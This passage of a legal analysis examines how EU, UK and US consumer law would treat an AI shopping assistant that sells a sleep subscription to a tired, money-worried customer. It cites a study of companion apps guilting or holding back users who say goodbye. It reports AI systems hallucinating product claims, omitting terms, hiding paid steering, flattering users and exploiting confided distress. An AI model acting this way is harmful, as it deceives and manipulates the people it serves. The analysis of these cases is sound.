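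Even when an advertisement is aimed at everyone, vulnerable people can count towards the significant minority whose misunderstanding makes it deceptive. In the sleep product example, the claim misled 15,000 of 100,000 people, and that 15% might be enough. The FTC would not have to identify the poor sleepers or show that the seller could foresee their weakness, but it would have to accept that the misunderstanding was reasonable.

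The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is more explicit about vulnerability than either the UCPD or the FTC's statement. It recognises that people may be vulnerable because of their age, physical or mental health, credulity or circumstances, and it allows for other causes. The court still considers the average member of a group, and the trader must still have been able to foresee the vulnerability. But the Act establishes in legislation what the Commission tried to establish in guidance, that a healthy adult can be vulnerable because of what is happening in their life. It sets no threshold for how serious those circumstances must be.

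### The wording of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The proposed DFA would also add a consumer's circumstances to the grounds of vulnerability in Article 5(3). According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal replaces "mental or physical infirmity" with "disability", keeps age and credulity, and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The added phrase comes from Article 9(c) of the UCPD, where it is a factor in deciding whether a practice is aggressive. In Article 5(3), it would help determine from whose perspective a court should judge the practice.

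Sibony and colleagues welcome the change. In their reading, it writes into law an existing view that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances rather than from a category such as age or disability. For example, a healthy 40-year-old whose partner has just died would no longer have to argue that grief is an infirmity to be considered vulnerable.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, is more critical. Its policy adviser Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) discusses the issue in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". Financial pressure, exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness can change how someone responds to selling, and companies can infer these weaknesses from people's behaviour. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the gravity threshold would exclude many people in these situations.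 A judge might well accept that bereavement impairs judgement but see tiredness as part of ordinary life, even though a seller can profit from both.

EDRi's wider view of digital markets gives reason to doubt any such threshold. Computer Weekly's *EU law could usher in transformative change to digital ecosystems* quotes the same adviser saying vulnerability is "inherent to the digital realm as we know it today".

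The new wording could help or harm consumers, depending partly on whether the present list is closed. If it is closed, as Ondrejová says, the proposal would add a ground that courts cannot currently use. If it is open, as the Commission says in its guidance, the proposal could reduce protection, because circumstances that now count without a gravity test would have to pass one.

The change from "infirmity" to "disability" could have a similar effect. A bad flu could easily count as an infirmity, at least in Ondrejová's broad sense, but hardly as a disability. Someone weakened by a short illness might then have to show that it was serious enough to impair their judgement. The European Commission states in its explanatory memorandum that the proposal maintains the level of consumer protection. This gives courts a reason not to interpret the new wording as reducing protection, but they would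 still have to apply whatever wording the legislature adopts.

Industry groups raised a different concern before the Commission published its proposal. At a roundtable held in Brussels in September 2026 by CCIA, a technology trade association, participants warned that if vulnerability depends on a person's circumstances at a particular moment, companies will have to collect or infer more about those circumstances, possibly including people's health or sexual orientation (CCIA, *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online*, 2026). That would conflict with data minimisation, the principle that companies should process no more personal data than they need. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, argued that the EU already has a mature framework based on defined categories, including special protection for children's data.

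This is a serious objection to any rule that would make traders look for vulnerable people. The proposal avoids part of the problem. Under its Articles 12 and 13, on personalised advertising and pricing, traders do not have to process additional data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. The objection is weak in Mara's case, because the retailer already holds the information and used it to make a sale.

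### Mara's bad sleep and money worries

The table shows how each version might apply to Mara, assuming that the proposed DFA would change only the grounds of vulnerability in Article 5(3), not its other conditions.

| Rule | Bad sleep | Money worries |
|---|---|---|
| UCPD, Article 5(2)(b) | Relevant if the retailer directs the offer at poor sleepers | Relevant only if it directs the offer at people short of money |
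| UCPD, Article 5(3), closed list | An infirmity if serious enough | Not a ground unless they make people more credulous |
| UCPD, Article 5(3), open list | Probably a ground | Possibly a ground |
| Proposed DFA, Article 5(3) | A ground if it amounts to a disability or is grave enough to impair judgement | A ground only if they are grave enough to impair judgement |
| UK Act | A matter of health or circumstances | A matter of circumstances |
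| FTC deception test | Relevant if the seller targets poor sleepers | Relevant only if the seller targets people short of money |

Her bad sleep is the stronger argument under most of these rules because it relates directly to the product. Someone who has slept badly for weeks may want to believe that a subscription will help, much as the Czech court thought sick people want to believe in a cure. Chronic insomnia would probably count as an infirmity under the current Article 5(3), but three restless nights probably would not. Under the proposed DFA, even someone with chronic insomnia might have to argue that it is a disability or that it impairs their judgement.

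Mara's money worries are harder to fit into the UCPD's vulnerability rule. Duivenvoorde distinguishes between people who are less able to deal with a commercial practice, people who are exposed to it more often and people who suffer more from its consequences. The rule concerns the first group. Losing 40 euros a month would hurt Mara more than it would hurt a wealthy customer, but that doesn't make her more likely to believe a claim about sleep. If anything, worrying about money should make her more careful. The debtors in the Commission's lottery example are different, because the product promises to solve the problem that makes them vulnerable.

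Mara's lawyer could answer that the two problems shouldn't be separated. A person who is exhausted and anxious about money at one in the morning may make worse decisions than someone with only one of these problems, and the gravity test in the proposed DFA leaves room for a court to consider them together. But combining them makes the group smaller. Many customers sleep badly, fewer also worry about money, and fewer still have told the retailer about both. The retailer could argue that such a narrow description describes only Mara, not the "clearly identifiable group" that the present Article 5(3) requires.

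Other parts of the proposed DFA would help her less than the Commission's earlier work suggested. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the Commission had identified problems including advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally. Article 12 of the proposal omits that ban and would instead prohibit advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses special categories of data, such as health data.

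What Mara said about her sleep might count as health data, so Article 12 could apply if the assistant's recommendation is an advertisement based on profiling. Article 12 would not cover her money worries. Article 13 protects vulnerable adults, but only against personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause them harm, so it does not help her if the retailer charges everyone 40 euros.

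## When a chatbot's words mislead

A case that the assistant misled Mara has to start with something it wrote or left out, however receptive she was. An EU authority would apply Article 6 of the UCPD to what the assistant wrote and Article 7 to what it left out, while the FTC would apply its deception test to both.

These tests don't require proof of intent, which makes them easier to apply to a language model. A court doesn't have to decide whether software can intend anything, or look for evidence that the retailer planned to deceive.

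### Answers the model made up

A language model can produce a false statement, which developers call a hallucination, as fluently as a true one. The retailer's assistant might tell a customer that the first month is free when the retailer made no such offer. The retailer would probably reply that no employee wrote the sentence, that it had tested the system and that the correct price was on its website.

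The Court of Justice has rejected similar defences in cases that did not involve AI. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency's brochure said that certain hotels were available only through that agency, which was untrue because the hotels had broken their agreement with it. The Court held that a false statement can be misleading under Article 6 even if the trader took proper care. The facts of *UPC Magyarország* (2015) look much like a chatbot's wrong answer in a private chat. A cable company gave one customer a wrong date when asked about a bill, and the customer faced extra charges after cancelling. The Court treated that single answer as a misleading practice, although it was an honest mistake and the customer could have found the right date elsewhere.

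The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada decided in 2024 under different law. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used the airline's website to find flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The website's chatbot wrote that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt booked at the full fare, applied for the reduction within a week and exchanged emails with the airline for months. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada did not refund the difference.

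Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything there, and that customers had no reason to think one part of the site more accurate than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

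Moffatt won under the law of negligent misrepresentation, which requires more than Article 6 does. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and was careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. A company with good testing records might have persuaded the tribunal that it had taken enough care, but those records would not defeat a claim under Article 6. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and does not bind courts in Europe or the United States.

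### Warnings that answers may be wrong

Companies that offer chatbots often warn users that the answers may contain mistakes. The Italian Competition Authority (2026), the same AGCM that fined Compass Banca, investigated three companies because it thought their warnings were inadequate. The three were the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and the Turkish company behind Nova AI, an app that gives access to other companies' chatbots.

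GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, a post on an advertising lawyers' blog, reports that before the investigation DeepSeek's users saw only a notice that they were using an AI system and that its replies were "for reference only". The notice was not translated into Italian. In its defence, DeepSeek said that no developer knew how to eliminate hallucinations and that it was meeting its duty of diligence by improving its training data and letting the model consult outside sources. This answers a complaint about the errors better than a complaint about failing to warn users of them.

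DeepSeek's case closed in December 2025, and Mistral's and Nova AI's in early 2026, all on the basis of binding commitments. According to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026), DeepSeek agreed to keep a warning in Italian below the chat box at all times and add another inside answers on medical, legal or financial questions. It also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, but it only has to report that it has taken the measures, not that the error rate has fallen. Mistral and Nova AI agreed to similar warnings. Nova AI also had to explain that it passes questions to other companies' models and does not combine their answers.

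The AGCM found no infringement and imposed no fines, so these cases do not establish that a missing warning is unlawful. If a company breaks its commitments, the authority can reopen the case and fine the company up to 10 million euros. In reasoning that could matter beyond these cases, the AGCM considered that choosing to use a chatbot, even a free one, is a commercial decision, the Italian code's term for a transactional decision. On that view, Mara made such a decision when she first opened the chat.

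A general warning to check the answers would help the retailer less than it helps DeepSeek. People ask DeepSeek about almost anything, and the warning gives them a fairer idea of the service they are choosing. Mara was dealing with a seller describing its own product. She would not learn from the warning that the promise of better sleep was unfounded, and she had no practical way to check it at one in the morning. People can reasonably expect a shop to know the price and effects of what it sells. The retailer could argue that any reasonably well-informed person now knows that chatbots make mistakes, but that is more plausible for a question about medieval history.

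### What the FTC has done about AI

The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned what companies say about AI rather than what an AI system says to a customer. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's work was as good as a human lawyer's. A January 2025 order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) mentions a later action against Air AI over claims about how well its conversational AI worked for customer service.

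The FTC went further in a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC* that Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented. Ferguson objected to penalising a developer merely because other people could use its general-purpose tool to deceive. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025. That reversal would not help Mara's retailer much, because the retailer itself uses the assistant to sell things.

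Ferguson has also said that the FTC should enforce existing law against illegal conduct involving AI no differently than in other cases, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). If it does, the FTC would judge a false claim about a sleep subscription the same way whether a copywriter or a model wrote it.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which is not yet final. The FTC reasons that AI companies advertise systems designed to give the best and most accurate answer, so users expect this. A company that secretly designs its system to pursue something else may therefore be deceiving them. The FTC treats ordinary hallucinations differently, because a system designed to give accurate answers can still get them wrong.

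The FTC's main concern is ideological steering, and much of the proposal is an argument against Colorado's AI law, but the reasoning is broader. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), the FTC names profit as one possible motive and says the motive does not change the law. A general chatbot that secretly favoured products whose makers paid its operator would fit the theory well. The exception for hallucinations probably would not protect a seller whose chatbot invents a product claim, because the claim is a false statement about the product, regardless of what the seller has promised about its AI.

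A company could avoid liability by disclosing the other objective. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) notes that the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what users expect, not buried in terms of service. PPC Land adds that telling users once is unlikely to be enough. The FTC also cites a figure suggesting that over 90% of users do not fact-check AI answers further. The figure is third-hand, taken from a Forbes column citing research by the AI developer Anthropic. If it is even roughly right, warnings like those in Italy, which tell users to check the answers, will change little.

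Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know about hidden objectives, but thinks parts of the statement depart from the FTC's usual analysis. The digital rights group EFF (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the statement, arguing that it is too vague and would make the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, in breach of the constitutional protection of free speech. The free speech objection is stronger for answers about politics than for a hidden sales commission, since American law has long allowed the FTC to act against deceptive advertising. Even a final version would carry limited weight, because a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency issues, as the law firm BCLP points out in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

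### True statements that mislead by selection

A shopping assistant can mislead a customer without saying anything false. Suppose a customer asks whether the sleep subscription is easy to cancel. The assistant truthfully answers that it takes two clicks, but does not mention that cancellation only takes effect after six months. An authority could rely on Article 6, because the overall presentation gives a false impression of the commitment, or on Article 7, because the answer omits the minimum term, which is material.

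Under Article 7, courts take account of the limits of the medium. A 20-second radio advertisement, for example, can't include every condition. But a chat has room for another sentence, so the retailer could hardly argue that the minimum term didn't fit. It might argue more plausibly that customers don't read long answers, but putting the minimum term in the ninth paragraph would amount to hiding it.

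The requirements are stricter once the assistant makes an invitation to purchase, for example by offering a named subscription for 40 euros a month and letting the customer sign up. Article 7(4) then treats certain information as material, including the product's main characteristics, the trader's identity and the total price, unless the context already makes it clear. An authority must still show that omitting this information was likely to affect the customer's decision, though it would not have to under the UK Act.

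In a conversation, the customer's questions also show what information matters. If someone asks how to cancel, the minimum term becomes important, even if it would have seemed a minor detail in a general advertisement. The assistant can use the same questions to select what to leave out. It might praise the low monthly price to one customer and the easy cancellation to another, and omit whatever each would find discouraging. All the statements could be true, and an authority that read only the retailer's standard product description would find nothing wrong.

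The authority would have to read the whole exchange. The answer about clicks would probably not mislead if the assistant had explained the minimum term two messages before the purchase, but the average consumer might well have forgotten an explanation given three weeks earlier, in a conversation about another product. A system trained to increase sales could learn to leave out the minimum term because mentioning it loses customers, and the retailer would be in breach even if nobody there had planned the omission.

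### Advertising in chatbots

ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that over 100,000 advertisers had used the system by 21 October, and that it was available in 89 countries. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that, less than 200 days after launch, the system's annualised revenue was a billion dollars.

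ChatGPT's ad system does more than match keywords. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI uses a language model to interpret what a user wants over several turns of conversation, run auctions and place sponsored content. Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI has also been testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a prompt. In these formats, the conversation determines which ad a person sees, but the ad is separate from the answer.

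Another format is closer to Mara's case. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents". A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The conversation is then advertising too, and a label on the original advertisement may be out of sight after ten messages. A recommendation that a supplier has paid for is even harder to recognise when it appears inside an ordinary answer, as in Mara's chat.

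Several EU rules require disclosure:

- Article 7(2) of the UCPD covers messages whose commercial intent is not clear from the context. "Intent" here means the message's commercial purpose, so an authority need not prove that the trader meant to hide it.
- Annex I bans paid promotion in editorial content, and paid advertisements or rankings in search results, unless the trader discloses the payment. An authority has to show only the payment and the missing disclosure.
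- The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires online commercial communications to be recognisable as such and to identify the business behind them.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online intermediaries, requires online platforms to label each advertisement and show who paid for it.

It is unclear whether the DSA's rule applies to chatbots. During the AGCM's three investigations, Italy's communications regulator argued that the chatbots were in effect search engines and so fell under the DSA. The AGCM disagreed, reasoning that the chatbots mostly generate answers from what they learned in training rather than return lists of links. It added that consumer law would apply in any case. *AI agents under antitrust and consumer protection*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reported in June 2026 that the Commission was still considering whether ChatGPT's search function counts as a very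 large online search engine under the DSA.

In the United States, the FTC can apply the ordinary test for deception. Its staff warned companies in 2023 to clearly identify advertisements within AI-generated content, according to Marketing Brew's *FTC continues to bang the drum about 'unfair' AI practices* (2023). The staff were concerned about systems that, "deliberately or not", steer people unfairly or deceptively into harmful decisions.

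The harm may be greater than that of an ordinary unlabelled advertisement. Hogan Lovells quotes a warning from the UK's CMA that AI agents may steer people towards products that are more profitable for the business but suit them less well. A customer who asks an assistant for a recommendation may never learn that a more suitable product exists, and so never get to compare the two as they could if they saw them side by side. Disclosure helps only if people notice and understand it, and experiments can test whether they do.

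### Posing as a person or a neutral adviser

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The rule does not apply if this is obvious to someone who fits the description of the average consumer, which the legislature borrowed for a different purpose. According to Hogan Lovells, the Commission's draft guidelines would have an AI agent identify itself wherever it is likely to deal with a person, for example with a label at the top of an email.

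Consumer law has no general ban on giving a chatbot a human name and a friendly manner. Under Article 6, an authority would have to show that deceiving customers about whom they were talking to was likely to affect a transactional decision. The deception might have that effect if people trust a human pharmacist's recommendation more than a computer's. It is less likely to matter to someone who only wants to know a shop's opening hours.

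Some messages could directly breach Annex I, which prohibits traders from falsely representing themselves as consumers. If the assistant told Mara that it had also lain awake at night until it tried the subscription, it would be inventing a customer's experience. An authority could argue that the ban applies without showing that she believed the message. The retailer might answer that nobody mistakes a labelled AI system for a customer.

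Telling users that they are talking to an AI system does not tell them whose interests it serves. It could make the problem worse if people assume that a machine has no reason to favour one product over another. Annex I also bans creating the false impression that a trader is not acting for business purposes. This ban could apply to a seller's chatbot that presents itself as an independent sleep adviser. If the pretence of neutrality is more subtle, the authority could argue under Article 6 that the assistant deceived the customer about the trader's motives. Under the FTC's proposed statement, the question would be what users reasonably expect from that particular system. They have more reason to expect neutrality from a general assistant than from one on a retailer's website.

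### Praise and flattery

Both EU and US law tolerate exaggerated praise, which lawyers call puffery. If a banner calls the subscription "the best sleep of your life", the retailer probably doesn't need to prove it. The authority would have to show that the average or reasonable consumer would understand the words as a factual claim and rely on them. Whether the retailer believed them makes no difference.

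The same words can mean more in a conversation. "Perfect for everyone" on a poster is obviously sales talk, but "This is perfect for you", after a customer has spent ten minutes describing a bad back, sounds like a conclusion based on that description. Article 6 lists a product's fitness for purpose, so the sentence could be misleading if the product is unsuitable for bad backs or if the system never took the customer's description into account. Shop assistants have always talked like this too, but a customer can often tell from their manner how seriously to take it.

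Rules against misleading statements are much harder to apply to flattery about the customer. If the assistant calls Mara sensible for finally looking after herself, it has said nothing about the subscription, its price or the retailer. The compliment may make her more likely to buy, but it is not a false claim about a subject listed in Article 6, and the assistant has not left out a fact that would correct it. The FTC would face a similar problem. If such praise is wrong, it must be because it pressures her or exploits her state of mind rather than because it deceives her.

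### The claim about feeling better within a week

When the assistant claims that most people like Mara feel better within a week, it specifies how many people benefit, who they are and how soon, and it implies that the subscription is the cause. Under Article 12 of the UCPD, a court or authority can require the trader to provide evidence for a factual claim and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. The FTC expects sellers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they make it, which for health claims usually means scientific evidence.

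If the model made up the claim, the retailer has no such evidence and would very probably lose under both EU and US law. The case would be less simple if the supplier had some figures. Suppose it asked 1,000 new subscribers how they felt after a week, and 90 of the 150 who answered said they felt better. That is 60% of those who answered but only 9% of those asked. People who noticed no difference may have been less likely to reply, so the survey does not show that most subscribers felt better.

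A better study could still leave the claim misleading. Suppose the supplier follows 200 people who sleep badly and gives half of them the subscription. After a week, 58 of the 100 subscribers feel better, but so do 52 of the other 100, because bad sleep often improves without help. It is literally true that most people felt better within a week, but the subscription may have helped only about six in 100, and a difference that small could easily be chance in a study of this size. The average consumer would take the assistant's claim to mean that the subscription works, so the claim's overall presentation would be deceptive even though the number is right.

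Mara has told the assistant that she sleeps badly and worries about money, so she would reasonably take the words "like her" as a further claim that the figure comes from people with similar problems. If it comes from all subscribers, including many who slept fairly well to begin with, the assistant has presented general information as if it were about people like her.

The claim's effect on her decision should be easy to show. Few people would pay 40 euros a month for a sleep subscription they did not expect to improve their sleep, and the FTC would presume the claim was material. The Annex I ban on false claims to cure illnesses is less certain to apply, because feeling better is not quite the same as being cured.

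### The silence about payment

The retailer could fairly say that its commercial purpose was obvious, since Mara was using its assistant on its own website. But she could not see that the supplier was paying for this recommendation. Retailers earn a margin on almost everything they sell and don't have to disclose it for each product. A payment that determines what the assistant recommends is different, because Mara would reasonably think the recommendation was based on what she had told the assistant.

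Whether the payment is material under Article 7 would depend on how it affected the recommendation. Suppose the retailer also sells a sleep course for a one-off price of 15 euros, and the assistant would have recommended it to someone with money worries if the subscription's supplier had not paid. Most people with money worries would want to know about the payment. If the subscription was the only sleep product in the catalogue, the payment did not affect the choice, and the retailer would have a better defence. The retailer could also point out that suppliers have long paid supermarkets for good shelf space without signs telling shoppers about it.

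An authority could avoid that argument if the ban on undisclosed payments in search results applied. The ban requires a consumer's "online search query". If Mara had asked the assistant to find something to help her sleep, her message would closely resemble a search query. If the assistant raised the subject itself, the ban is harder to apply. The UCPD's definition of ranking supports a broad reading of the ban, since it covers the prominence a trader gives to products regardless of the technology used. The retailer could argue, as the AGCM has, that a chatbot is not a search engine, but an assistant that looks up products in a shop's catalogue is closer to a search engine than DeepSeek is without its search function.

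The FTC would argue that the assistant implied that its recommendation was honest and left out the fact that would have corrected this impression. It would have to show that the payment mattered to a reasonable consumer, and the cheaper course would be good evidence. The retailer could have avoided most of the problem by having the assistant say in the same message that the supplier had paid for the recommendation. Disclosing this only in the terms of service would not have been enough.

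## Emotional pressure, undue influence and unfairness

The assistant may have said nothing false when it reminded Mara of her bad nights and money worries, so a complaint about that message has to be about pressure. An EU authority would argue that the message was an aggressive practice, and the FTC would argue that it was unfair.

### Harassment, coercion and undue influence

Harassment, coercion or undue influence breaches Article 8 of the UCPD only if it is likely both to impair a consumer's freedom of choice and to change their decision. A salesman who shouts at a customer who has already decided to buy probably hasn't breached Article 8.

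The directive defines only undue influence, so courts have to give "harassment" and "coercion" their ordinary meaning. An assistant that keeps sending offers after a customer has refused five times comes close to harassment. One that threatens to cancel a customer's existing order unless she subscribes uses coercion. Mara received one reminder and no threat, so her lawyer would probably argue undue influence, meaning that the retailer used a position of power to pressure her.

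The factor in Article 9 closest to Mara's case is a trader's deliberate use of a misfortune or grave circumstance they know about. An undertaker who tells a new widow that a cheap coffin would shame her husband is a clear example.

The requirement of knowledge is stricter than the foreseeability in Article 5(3), and it is awkward to apply if no employee has read the chat record. The directive doesn't address what a trader "knows" through its software. Still, a shop could hardly claim ignorance of something its sales staff had used to close a sale. The retailer's claim not to have known would be similarly weak, because its assistant stores what customers confide and uses it to sell.

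Gravity is the harder requirement for Mara to meet. A judge might not consider a few weeks of bad sleep and money worries as grave as a bereavement. But the judge could still consider that the assistant made its offer at one in the morning, because timing is a separate factor with no gravity requirement.

### What the Court of Justice counts as pressure

The Court of Justice has ruled on aggressive practices only a few times. *Wind Tre* (2018) began with an Italian case from 2012. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 130/18* (2018) explains that two phone companies sold SIM cards with preloaded and activated services that could incur fees, without telling buyers beforehand. The Court held that this could amount to inertia selling, or demanding payment for something the consumer did not ask for. Annex I of the UCPD bans inertia selling as aggressive in all circumstances.

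The Court reasoned that consumers ask for a service only if they choose it freely, and that people who don't know about a service or its cost have not chosen it. The Court therefore didn't need to find that anyone had pressured a buyer. The law blog post *SIM cards with pre-installed services can be an aggressive practice* (2018) notes that the Court departed from its advocate general's opinion but avoided some of the harder issues. The ruling would help Mara if the assistant had activated the subscription itself and billed her later. But she knew the price and agreed to pay it, so the ruling helps her much less.

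*ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019) is more about pressure. A Polish phone company let customers order a contract online or by telephone, then sent a courier with the papers. Customers had to make their final decision while the courier was there. The Polish consumer authority considered this aggressive, since few people study standard terms while a courier is waiting at the door.

Agence Europe's *Court clarifies notion of unfair commercial practice* reports that the Court held the sales method was not always aggressive, and that the courier's presence was not enough to make it so. Failing to send each customer all the terms in advance was also not undue influence in itself, provided the customer had been able to read them beforehand. The practice would become aggressive if the company or its courier knowingly put pressure on customers in a way that significantly impaired their freedom of choice.

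According to the law firm Vogel & Vogel (2019), the Court's examples of such pressure include making the consumer uncomfortable or confusing their thinking, such as by warning that the terms will be worse if they sign later. The judgment also mentions a courier who tells the customer that a refusal could lead to a bad evaluation from the courier's employer. The courier appeals to pity without threatening the customer, so the example is a useful precedent for chatbots that plead with people.

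By the same reasoning, offering Mara a subscription at one in the morning would not be aggressive merely because of the hour. *Compass Banca* supports this conclusion, since the Court held that framing an offer to exploit a bias does not in itself involve pressure. An authority would have to find something in the assistant's messages that made it harder for her to refuse.

### Does a trusted assistant hold a position of power?

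Mara's lawyer could begin by arguing that Mara knows much less than the retailer. The retailer has a record of her worries and can find out which messages have persuaded similar customers, while she knows nothing about how the assistant chooses its words. In a policy brief calling for an ambitious Digital Fairness Act, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that structural asymmetries of power and information in digital markets help companies undermine people's autonomy. Trust adds to the imbalance. Mara confided in the assistant because it seemed to be helping her, and people are less guarded with someone they confide in than with a salesman.

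The retailer would answer that power over people means being able to do something to them. A landlord can evict a tenant and a creditor can demand repayment, but the retailer can do nothing to Mara if she refuses the subscription. She can close the chat and buy something for her sleep elsewhere, or buy nothing. Nearly every trader knows more about its products than its customers do, and a good pharmacist also knows a lot about regular customers' troubles. If superior knowledge were enough, almost every trader would be in a "position of power".

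The objection is correct that knowledge alone does not give a trader a position of power, but it sets the threshold for power too high. The courier in *Orange Polska* who worries aloud about getting a bad evaluation can't do anything to the customer either, yet the Court accepted that such a remark could be unlawful pressure. A better test seems to be whether the trader has used its advantage to make refusal painful. By that test, the retailer has a position of power once the assistant uses what Mara confided to overcome her reluctance.

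The outcome would then depend on the wording. The assistant might use something she had confided to help her decide, by writing, "You mentioned that money is tight, so bear in mind that this costs 40 euros a month." If it wrote, "You told me you can't go on like this. Do you really want another night like the last one?", it would be using her distress to make refusing feel like a failure to look after herself. An authority could reasonably call the second message pressure, although it would still have to show that the message was likely to significantly impair an average consumer's freedom of choice. A single question on a screen might not do that, but repeating it each time she hesitated would make a stronger case.

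### The American unfairness test

The US test for unfairness is demanding partly because Congress thought the FTC had used its powers too boldly. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the agency proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes in 1978. The *Washington Post* warned that this would make the agency a "great national nanny", and Congress curbed its powers. In 1980 the FTC issued a policy statement with a narrower definition of unfairness, which became the core of the 1994 statutory test. Under that test, the FTC may consider established public policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

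Under that test, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Such an injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. Under the 1980 statement, trivial or speculative harm does not count, and emotional impact does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. If the assistant had only made Mara feel guilty, the FTC would have a weak case. But her 40 euros a month is a financial loss, and the statement allows the FTC to add up small losses across many people. If the same kind of message led 5,000 customers to keep a useless subscription for three months, together they would lose 600,000 euros.

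The retailer's best defence would be that Mara could have avoided the loss by closing the chat. American law generally expects people to look after themselves if they know what they are buying and can walk away. But the 1980 statement makes an exception when sellers hinder free choice, and one of its examples is undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as seriously ill cancer patients offered fraudulent cures. Undue influence can therefore help the FTC explain why a buyer could not reasonably avoid an injury. Mara is far less susceptible than those patients, and the FTC would need evidence that messages like these impair people's judgement rather than merely appeal to them.

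It is also unclear which benefits the FTC should weigh. The retailer would want to count all the advantages of an assistant that remembers what customers say, such as not having to explain a bad back twice. The FTC would reply that the practice at issue is using confidences to overcome a refusal, and that the retailer could stop doing this while keeping the assistant's memory. If the FTC is right, there are few benefits to weigh against the harm.

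### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

The best evidence on emotional pressure by chatbots comes from companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or confidant. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user says goodbye instead of just closing the app. In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones. A farewell lets the app detect that it is about to lose the user's attention, on which its income from advertising and subscriptions partly depends.

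The researchers tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye message. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to about 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

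De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
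| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A promise of "one more thing" before the user goes | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper reports that engagement increased by up to 14 times, but from a low baseline, because people who received a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing afterwards. The most effective reply added about 80 seconds.

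People stayed because the promise of "one more thing" made them curious, while the other replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. Greater enjoyment of the conversation did not explain why they stayed, and the researchers found no sign that guilt did. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. About three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it, as if they might hurt the software's feelings.

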